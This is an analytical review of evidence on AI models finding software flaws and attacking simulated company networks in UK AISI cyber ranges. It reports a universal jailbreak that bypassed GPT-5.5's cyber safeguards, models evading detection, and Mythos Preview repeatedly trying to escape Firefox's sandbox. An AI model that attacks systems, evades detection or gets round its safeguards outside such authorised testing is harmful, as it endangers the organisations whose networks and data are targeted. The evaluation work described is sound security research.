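Carlini and colleagues had to keep most of their findings secret in April, so they used a sample to support their larger claim. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand. Their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings were as good, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

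Anthropic sorts its findings and sends the most severe ones to human reviewers first, so the 198 findings were not a random sample. If they had been, the margin of error would be between four and five percentage points, and the true rate of agreement would very probably be above 80%. The sample may also have contained many memory errors, which are easier to confirm and rate than logic flaws. If the contractors saw the model's ratings before choosing their own, that would have raised the agreement further.

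By 22 May, reviewers had checked a larger batch of 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. At that rate, about 3,870 of the 6,202 findings the model rated high or critical would deserve it. So the claim of thousands of serious flaws probably holds, but the model's count was about 60% too high.

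The November dashboard seems to contradict this, since it shows exact agreement on severity in 88% of 1,868 findings. Among these, the firms rated 1,373 of Claude's 1,430 high or critical findings just as seriously (96%), far above the 62.4% from May. The most likely explanation is selection. The November comparison covers only findings on Anthropic's public ledger, which lists what the company has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws. A finding that reviewers rejected or downgraded lowers the May figure but may never reach the ledger. Selection probably also inflated agreement in the original 198.

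Maintainers rate the flaws lower still. Garrity compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic explains that projects apply their own severity rules, which Claude can't see when it rates a flaw. That may well account for the gap, but it is a reason to trust the maintainers' ratings more, since their rules reflect how people use the software.

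### Sealed findings

Anthropic follows coordinated disclosure, reporting a flaw privately and publishing the details only after a fix or a deadline. The deadline is usually 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first. This protects users, but outsiders must wait months to check Anthropic's claims. The security expert Bruce Schneier found that unacceptable. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complained in June 2026 that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

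Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing hashes. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can work out the document from the string or write two documents that share a string. A developer can therefore publish the string now and the document later, and anyone can then run the function on the document to check whether the strings match.

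A match proves that the developer had exactly this document when the hash appeared, but not that the flaw it describes is real or serious, or that a model rather than a person found it. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files could be empty. A dishonest developer could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and reveal only the ten that turned out well. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash from the ledger, even after withdrawing the finding, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The ledger's dates deserve some caution because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash went online.

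The April assessment included 15 hashes, and Anthropic promised to open each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In July, all 15 were still closed. Two flaws that are now public fit the descriptions in the assessment, one in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, and one in Botan, a cryptography library. But until Anthropic opens the hashes, readers can only guess whether these are the same flaws, and the method is meant to make guessing unnecessary.

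The ledger, which Anthropic started in May, has a better record after a slow start. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted 27 fixed findings and 10 more that had passed the 90-day limit without any details. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed nearly a hundred public records from the CVE system, the standard catalogue of known flaws. They cover the Linux kernel, OpenSSL (which encrypts much of the internet's traffic), FreeBSD and the database PostgreSQL, among others. Some describe logic flaws that no crash checker could have confirmed, such as one that let a stranger become an administrator of the chat system Rocket.Chat.

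The totals have also grown. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the first counts of reports and patches to a public mailing list, so the latest counts can be compared with an outside record.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
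| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, so the top row doesn't count confirmed flaws. The share of reports that led to a patch rose from 6% to 12%. That is still low, but many of the reports were recent, and some projects had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. The 629 patches are the firmest number in the table, and a respectable total for one year's search by one company, though far short of thousands of critical flaws.

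Garrity noticed in September that Anthropic had withdrawn more ledger entries (245) than it had marked as fixed (202), and questioned the company's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. The withdrawals are weak evidence against that claim, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when somebody edits the report and gives it a new hash. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed a total of 421 patched findings at the time, more than twice as many as the ledger. This discrepancy is harder to explain, though some patched findings may have been missing from the ledger because their details weren't yet due for release. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones.

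### The price of a search

The oldest flaw in the April assessment had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Anthropic ran its agent on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and the run that found this flaw cost under $50.

The smaller figure would be the price only for someone who knew beforehand which run would succeed, and therefore roughly where the flaw was. Everyone else has to pay for the failed runs too. If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of one success is c/p. Here the average run cost about $20 and one in a thousand found the flaw, so the expected cost is $20 ÷ 0.001, or about $20,000.

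One success in a thousand runs is too little evidence for a precise cost estimate. It is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about one in 180 to one in 40,000, so the expected cost of another find this good could be as low as $3,600 or as high as $800,000. The runs also produced several dozen lesser findings, and if those count as successes, the cost per finding was only a few hundred dollars. None of these figures includes the wages of the people who checked the reports.

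### When most reports are false

Checking costs more than one might expect, because flaws are rare. Suppose that a program has 1,000 files and that 10 of them contain one real flaw each. A tool catches 80% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the clean files, which sounds like a good tool. It produces 8 true reports. But there are 990 clean files, and 5% of 990 is 49.5, so it also produces about 50 false ones. The share of reports that are real is

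8 / (8 + 49.5) ≈ 14%

A maintainer who opens these reports one by one will find that six out of seven are worthless. Now add a second check, which passes 95% of the real reports and 5% of the false ones. About 7.6 real reports and 2.5 false ones remain, and the share becomes

7.6 / (7.6 + 2.5) ≈ 75%

The second check removes 47 false reports and misses less than half a real flaw on average. It only works this well if its mistakes are independent of the first tool's. A reviewer that misunderstands the code in the same ways as the first tool will pass far more than 5% of the false reports. Running the program is a better second check than asking for another opinion, because a crash doesn't depend on how anyone reads the code.

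The result also depends on how many flaws are left. If the maintainers fix nine of the ten and run the same tool again, only about 1.6% of its first-stage reports will be real, and 23% after the second check. The tool will seem much worse because the software has improved. Each new scan of a well-kept project should therefore produce a larger share of false reports than a scan of a neglected one, unless the tools improve too.

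### What maintainers say

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, AI-written bug reports to open-source projects were mostly worthless until a few months before May 2026. They looked plausible and took seconds to generate, but an engineer needed much longer to refute them. Mozilla's early experiments, in which older models read code without running it, also raised too many false alarms to be practical.

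Mozilla credits the turnaround to better models and to a harness that makes the model build and run a test for each suspected flaw. If the test doesn't reproduce the problem, the harness drops the report. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 security bugs in Firefox 150 alone. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

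This is some of the best evidence for Anthropic's account, since Mozilla's engineers had to fix the flaws themselves. But a high rating doesn't show that a flaw can be exploited, because Mozilla rates memory errors by their symptoms and usually doesn't try to exploit them. It would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. Most single flaws aren't enough to take over Firefox. In Mozilla's logs, Mythos Preview repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

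The maintainers of curl, a tool that transfers data on billions of devices, are less impressed. When Mythos Preview searched curl in the spring, it reported five vulnerabilities. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, stressed that there was only one in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, says curl stopped paying people who report flaws because so many reports were false.

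After the model found one flaw in curl, the project's contributors looked harder, and a later release fixed 18 more, a record for curl, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. All 18 were of medium or low severity. Even so, they suggest that the model found only one flaw because it missed others, not because curl was in excellent shape. One of the 18 had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there when the model searched. Anthropic's published totals don't show such misses, because they count only what the model reported.

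In November, curl joined a scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one automated email. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the weakness it described. A crash checker can't catch that kind of mistake, because the disagreement is about what the code should do.

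By curl's standard, 11% of the claims were right. But 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem in the code, which is close to the rate at which Anthropic's outside firms confirm findings. The percentages differ because the 91% includes any real problem, while the 11% includes only those that matter for security. Curl had also raised its bar for low-severity flaws by then, which made the 11% somewhat lower than it would otherwise have been. Stenberg draws much the same conclusion in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, saying that the reports are high in quality but use the word "vulnerability" far too readily. The reports were too long, and most of the fixes still took human work. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

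Anthropic isn't alone in finding unknown flaws in real software. AISLE says it found all 12 flaws fixed in one OpenSSL security release, and Fort quotes the project's technology chief praising the quality of the reports. AISLE also found at least one OpenSSL flaw, and supplied the fix, well before Anthropic reported it. For the Linux kernel, Anthropic's ledger now lists two publicly recorded flaws that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. These records confirm a small part of the April claims about Linux, for which nearly all the evidence was still secret.

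### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

If cheap public models can find the flaws Mythos Preview found, keeping the strongest models from the public does less to slow attackers. Anthropic concedes part of this, as Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

In April, Fort's company gave eight small or inexpensive models the faulty FreeBSD function on its own, told them where the function's data came from, and asked each to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight worked it out fully. Another reported that the code was sound.

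Readers quickly objected that this wasn't the same task. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one pointed out that searching a million lines for a flaw is very different from judging a few lines that contain one. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the models had hints about what to look for. The OpenBSD costs support the objection, since almost all of the $20,000 went on runs that didn't find the flaw, and someone who already knows which function to examine can skip most of that search.

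In a more damaging follow-up test, Fort gave six of the models both the faulty FreeBSD function and the repaired version, three times each. They flagged the faulty one in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18. At that rate, a scan of the 1,000 files in the earlier example would produce 10 true reports and 660 false ones. Fort accepted the result and argued that the software around the model has to remove such errors.

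AISLE then built that software. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano, and has it recheck each suspected flaw several times. The scanner went through about 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files in ten hours and flagged hundreds of possible bugs. Fort's team examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. Model usage for all the experiments, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in total.

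This answers the objection about pointing the model at the code, at least for some flaws. Comparing the $100 with Anthropic's $20,000 is less fair, because the $100 excludes the cost of human review and bought no working exploit. AISLE also sells a system of this kind, so it benefits if people believe the system matters more than the model.

A security researcher who writes as clearbluejar tested the claim independently in *System Over Model, Tested*. The test ran AISLE's scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files, using two models small enough for a home computer. Neither run reported the famous flaw. Gemma 4 31B wrongly concluded that the code contained a safety check, and gpt-oss-20b found the flaw but dropped it when its own reviews disagreed. Gemma also marked 30 other reports as valid, but only one described a real defect.

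The search succeeded when clearbluejar repeated it on the right file. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs, and gpt-oss-20b's review kept it in 11 of 14 tries. An additional check for whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut Gemma's 30 reports to five. The check also kept the famous flaw when clearbluejar fed that in separately. But clearbluejar designed the check after reading the 30 false alarms and knowing the right answer, so it needs a trial on software whose flaws nobody has listed yet.

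*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes using a custom harness with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1 to reproduce some of Anthropic's finds and then discover new zero-days in other basic software. AISLE has also found new flaws. Of the eight security advisories that FreeBSD published in April 2026, three credit Anthropic and three credit AISLE, according to Fort in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*. This count does not show how serious each flaw was or how much human work went into finding it, but it makes it hard to argue that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws.

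On the evidence so far, a good harness and enough repetition can make up for much of a weaker model's disadvantage in finding flaws. Nobody has yet shown the same for turning a flaw into a working exploit, where one of Anthropic's two models succeeded 181 times and the other twice. Fort's small models could discuss how someone might attack FreeBSD, but none of them built or ran an exploit, and none found the method that Mythos Preview used to get around the main obstacle. Opus 4.6 did exploit the same flaw in another company's test, with human guidance.

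## Attacks on simulated company networks

An exploit for one program gets an attacker into one machine, but the data worth stealing, such as a customer database or research files, is usually elsewhere on the network, behind other machines and passwords. To find out whether a model can reach that data, testers build a cyber range, a simulated network that the model can attack without harming anyone.

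AISI, like most testers, started with capture-the-flag puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved on because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

In a small puzzle, anything odd is probably a clue, but on a network of twenty machines most oddities mean nothing, so the model has to plan which ones to investigate. It also has to combine its discoveries. A password from one machine is useful only if the model still has it hours later, when it reaches the server that accepts it. Mistakes also last longer than in a small puzzle. If the model wrongly decides early that a server is unreachable and never rechecks, it may spend the rest of the attempt avoiding the only way through.

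A model's scores on hacking puzzles and simulated networks can be far apart. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the model solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time but completed the attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

### The Last Ones

That network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network), according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts with access to the network but no credentials, and must copy data out of a protected database. AISI planted a route to the database and divided it into 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

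The steps include scouting the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and taking a program apart to see how it works. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, which the testers use to track progress towards the database. AISI publishes the average number of steps a model completes and the number of attempts that reach the end.

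In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps over ten runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Most of that lead came from the three runs in which Mythos Preview completed every step. The other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

Some steps are much harder than others, so an average of 22 steps does not mean that the model can do 69% of an attack. An attacker who stops at step 22 may have gained nothing of value, or may already have enough passwords to do damage in some other way.

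Full solves are closer to what a company worries about, but they exaggerate small changes in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, a model that completed each step 96.3% of the time would finish the whole chain about 30% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). Raising the success rate per step to 98.4% would double the full-solve rate to 60%. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but on any long chain a modest gain in reliability can still raise the full-solve rate sharply.

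AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and its full-solve rate doubled. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports this result and also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had earlier given GPT-5.5's score as 2 of 10, and may have run the model again or recounted the original runs. The two figures differ by only one run, so the change isn't a sign that GPT-5.5 improved, and neither figure is enough to tell whether it was better or worse than the first Mythos Preview.

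These scores also depend on how much computing AISI allowed. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the best models were still making progress when they reached the limit.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but no model had solved it when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 first completed The Last Ones, so the number of steps is evidently a poor guide to difficulty.

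Those early failures were also poor evidence about attacks on industrial equipment, because both models got stuck in the ordinary office IT that an attacker has to pass through before reaching the control system. AISI itself made this point about Mythos Preview. The newer version of the model then solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. These successes are stronger evidence than the earlier failures, since the model had to get through both the office IT and the control system.

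### Zero Energy

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both contain a weak route that AISI built in for models to find. This means the testers know that the task is possible and can list and count the steps in advance. But companies don't design their networks so that an attack will succeed.

AISI planted no weaknesses in Zero Energy, a range that simulates the IT network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The five months of work on it included threat modelling, in which the builders work out who might attack and how. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no workable attack path.

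AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The times and costs are medians.

| Model | Runs solved | Time | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Thesis9, AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

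Every completed Astra run succeeded, so a break-in costs roughly as much as a single run, at least on this network. GPT-6.2 Astra was also nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra.

Some press coverage compared the fastest run, which took a little over five hours, with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it. A useful comparison would be with a team of skilled human attackers on the same network.

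AISI was most struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen models do in its ranges before. Both models solved the range the first time AISI used it, and there was no published solution for them to memorise. They probably drew on a great deal of general knowledge about how company networks fail, as human experts do.

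### What ten or twelve runs can show

Runs on a range are long and expensive, so testers do few of them, and chance has a large effect on the scores. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the model's true success rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.

For small samples a common choice is the Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in k of n runs and p = k/n, the two ends of the interval are

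[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The terms that contain z² pull the middle of the interval towards 50%. With ten runs the pull is strong, and with thousands it almost disappears.

The first Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, for which the formula gives 35.6% plus or minus 24.8 percentage points, or about 11% to 60%. The later version succeeded in 6 of 10, which gives an interval of about 31% to 83%. A true success rate of 45% is well within both intervals.

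Overlapping intervals don't prove that the two versions are equally good, however. A more direct check uses their combined total of nine successes in twenty runs. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would split those nine at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The later version is probably better, since it also solved Cooling Tower, but its score on The Last Ones is only weak evidence of that. AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

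GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 is much more informative. A model with a true success rate of p has a probability of p¹² of succeeding twelve times in a row. The exact two-sided 95% interval has its lower end at the rate for which this probability is 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

So the result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. A one-sided calculation, which puts the whole 5% allowance for error at the low end, gives 78%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the two-sided bound is about 72%. Someone who distrusted AISI's reason for excluding the interrupted run could count it as a failure, which would lower the bound to 62%, still more than half.

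Failures need the same care. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, so a model reported as unable to solve a range may only have needed a few more tries.

These intervals describe what would happen if AISI reran the same model on the same network, with the same tools and token budget. They don't account for the possibility that the network is unrepresentative. If every run exploited the same thing the builders overlooked, twelve successes on Zero Energy are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

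If we count networks instead of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra has succeeded on one out of one, and the same exact method gives a lower bound of 2.5% on its success rate across networks. Even that bound would hold only if AISI had picked the network at random from real ones, but AISI built it. More runs on Zero Energy can't fix this, but runs on several independently built networks would help.

### A foothold inside the network

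AISI misconfigured Zero Energy, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models still had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started from assumed compromise, as if they had already gained a foothold in the network.

The test shows that the Astra models could get from a weak position inside the network to control of their targets, but it gives much less reason to think that they could have broken in from the internet. To address this, the next version of the range will start some runs outside the network and others with a deliberate foothold inside it.

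The mistake can't easily explain the gap between the models, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have had the same head start and still failed every time. Real attackers also often have a foothold, since they can trick an employee into giving up a password or buy one from another criminal. Zero Energy had no employees to trick, so the mistake put the models roughly where a successful phishing email might have.

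AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so Zero Energy shows what an attacker might gain by defeating the safeguards on the public versions, but not how hard that would be. In an earlier test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypassed refusals for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI says it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions than the version AISI tested.

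### Nobody on watch

The lack of defenders is a more serious limit than the foothold, because it affects every step of the attack. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched for intruders and responded to them. The earlier ranges were easier still, because they had neither defenders nor defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI has wanted to change this since at least February 2025, when Ghanem was describing ranges with defensive tools.

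A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acted on, an attacker would get through all 32 unnoticed only 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). If the chance per step were 1%, the attacker would get through 72% of the time. Nobody knows the right figure for an AI agent, and it must vary enormously between companies, but a model that always solves an unmonitored range could plausibly fail most of the time on a well-monitored one.

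GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which gives a security team that works through the night plenty of time to notice the attack. But a company with no security staff overnight might not find out until the next morning.

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but Astra was hardly better at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests. Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for Sol. On Irregular's short challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 85%.

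That comparison probably favours defenders, but a range without defenders may also make a model look clumsier than it is. If noise has no consequences, the model has no reason to be careful, and the fastest way through the network may well be a noisy one. Testers would have to tell the model to avoid detection, and penalise it for failing, to find out how quiet it can be.

Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes an experiment that included a defender in the simulated network. An automated system closed network ports and changed rules while AI agents attacked, and the agents' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. Alias Robotics develops this kind of software, so it has an interest in the result. The success rates also vary widely, so what the defender could do and what it was defending must have mattered a great deal. Still, one would expect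 a defender to lower the success rate, and the result supports treating scores from undefended simulations as too high for defended networks.

### Do the results apply to real companies?

AISI thinks the results mean that models can now compromise a more secure network without human help. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model that has passed a test can do at least that much, and might do more with better prompting or a larger budget. AISI also says it has had to revise its forecasts upwards repeatedly this year and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

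The score is a floor for what GPT-6.2 Astra can do on the Zero Energy range, under the conditions AISI set. It isn't a floor for how often the model would succeed against real businesses, because they may have security teams and most have larger networks. A larger network gives an attacker more ways in but also more to search. Zero Energy also has no cloud systems, which many companies now depend on, so the test provides no evidence about those.

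The NCSC published an official response the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by Peter Haigh. It says the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the NCSC wants organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so its response isn't an independent check on the test. But the advice would be sensible even if the models were considerably weaker than the test suggests.

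Sceptics have been pointing to the gap between ranges and real networks since April. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* rightly stressed that Mythos Preview already had access to the network and faced no defenders. But it went too far in concluding that the model couldn't reliably attack hardened networks on its own. AISI hadn't tested that, and had said only that it couldn't be sure either way. By November, two other models were reliably breaking through a much better-secured range. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because of a test's limits risks making the same mistake, since the model may still succeed when a later test removes those limits.

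Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI says that its results support OpenAI's view that the model can carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Both can be true because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A network of well-secured machines can still be weak because of how the machines trust each other, and AISI's range also had a misconfiguration. Until testers agree on a definition, a claim that a model can or can't defeat a hardened target is hard to interpret without a description of the target.

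Another objection is that attackers don't yet seem to be doing what the tests suggest they could. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is a fair reason to doubt that a capable model leads directly to a wave of break-ins, but it is weak evidence about the Astra models, because GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old then and GPT-6.2 Astra wasn't yet on sale.

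The best argument that the results matter outside the laboratory is that many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November, warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. A small firm with old, unpatched systems and nobody monitoring them is more like The Last Ones, which models could already complete in the spring. The test's lack of defenders gives that firm little reason to discount the results, because the firm has no defenders either. A bank with a round-the-clock security team has more reason to doubt them. It can treat Zero Energy as a warning of what an intruder could do if its team missed the first signs, but the test doesn't measure how often the team would miss them.

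## How compute, tools and cheating change a score

GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy under more favorable conditions. The same is true of most failures, because a score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. A low token limit, a poor harness or a refusal can make a model look less capable than it is, while undetected cheating makes it look more capable. To measure these effects, AISI and others have given the same models more tokens, better tools or extra information, and have searched the records of runs for cheating.

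### Larger token budgets

An agent that runs out of tokens gets the same zero as one that could never have solved the task. For a long time this hardly mattered, because extra tokens usually didn't help. Models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and Irregular checked whether that was still true. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, far more than most testers do. No model could read 50 million tokens at once, so AISI's harness used compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary when space runs short.

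Older and newer models both did better with more tokens, and the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

To show how much the token budget matters, AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, and each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. At that rate, the model would need about 180 million tokens to reach 40%. More compute keeps raising the score, but each additional point takes more tokens than the last.

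AISI's larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, covered ten models and 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each task and the same limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the limit, but the researchers set a low bar for this. A score counted as still rising if, over the last doubling of tokens, it grew at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. With 355 attempts per model, two successes in that doubling would be enough. The budget was therefore too small to reveal any model's ceiling, though the ceilings may have been close.

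Gains were larger on simulated networks. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no special skill needed from the person running the model. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had stopped improving, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and Mythos Preview at a high one.

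### Why a capped score is a lower bound

AISI records how many tokens each successful attempt had used when it found the flag. From this it can calculate the score at any budget t up to the limit:

S(t) = attempts that succeeded within t tokens / all attempts

A larger t can add successes but can't remove any, so S(t) never falls. A score at 2.5 million tokens is therefore a lower bound on what the same model would score at 50 million in the same harness, although chance or cheating can still make a measured score too high. Testers can also use the formula to draw the whole curve from one set of long runs, but an agent might have worked differently if it knew it had a small budget.

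The argument depends on the run ending when the model submits a correct flag. If nobody tells the model that it has the right answer, it may replace that answer with a wrong one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and their AISI colleagues saw this on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models reached good answers and then made them worse. Attackers usually don't have this problem, because an exploit that works has a visible effect.

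Defenders may benefit less than attackers from extra compute. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared how spending affected results on Cybench, the set of contest puzzles, and on BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark. Success on Cybench rose with the budget, though much more on some tasks than on others. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than several weaker performers, and extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. One defensive benchmark is too little to establish a general difference between attack and defence, but the result is a reason not to assume that larger budgets help both sides equally.

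A token cap also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take on 78 hacking puzzles and 211 software tasks. The tokens required rose roughly with human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could.

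The compute budget also affects comparisons between models, because newer models make better use of a large budget. A test with a small budget can make two generations look closer in ability than they are. Average scores also don't show where newer models got worse. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

### What the extra tokens cost

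At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. Testers still have reason to economise because they repeat many tasks several times. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model.

Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success at several budgets. This cost is high at tiny budgets because almost every run fails. As the budget grows, the cost falls because more runs succeed, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already taken an approach that won't work. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget for testing.

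A criminal with thousands of possible victims would probably stop spending on each one at about the point where the cost per success starts to rise. Someone who wants to break into one particular organisation may keep paying long after that. A test meant to find the most a model can do also has to spend past that point.

### Better harnesses

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, asked which models a harness helps most in finding flaws. They scanned the source code of a program in commercial use that passes requests to language models. They call the program Conduit to protect its users, and its flaws were not public at the time. The harness picked out about 150 suspicious files and gave them to an agent to investigate. The same model then rechecked its findings in a new session, and the researchers put the surviving reports through further review.

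One study tested four models with a bare request to look for vulnerabilities, and then with a detailed prompt and a map of the code. The map listed which functions call which others and where outside data flows. Each confirmed flaw earned from 2 points (low severity) to 5 (critical). The detailed prompt and map raised the total score by 86% for Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, by 36% for GLM-5.1, by 20% for the inexpensive Composer-2.5, and by 2% for GPT-5.5.

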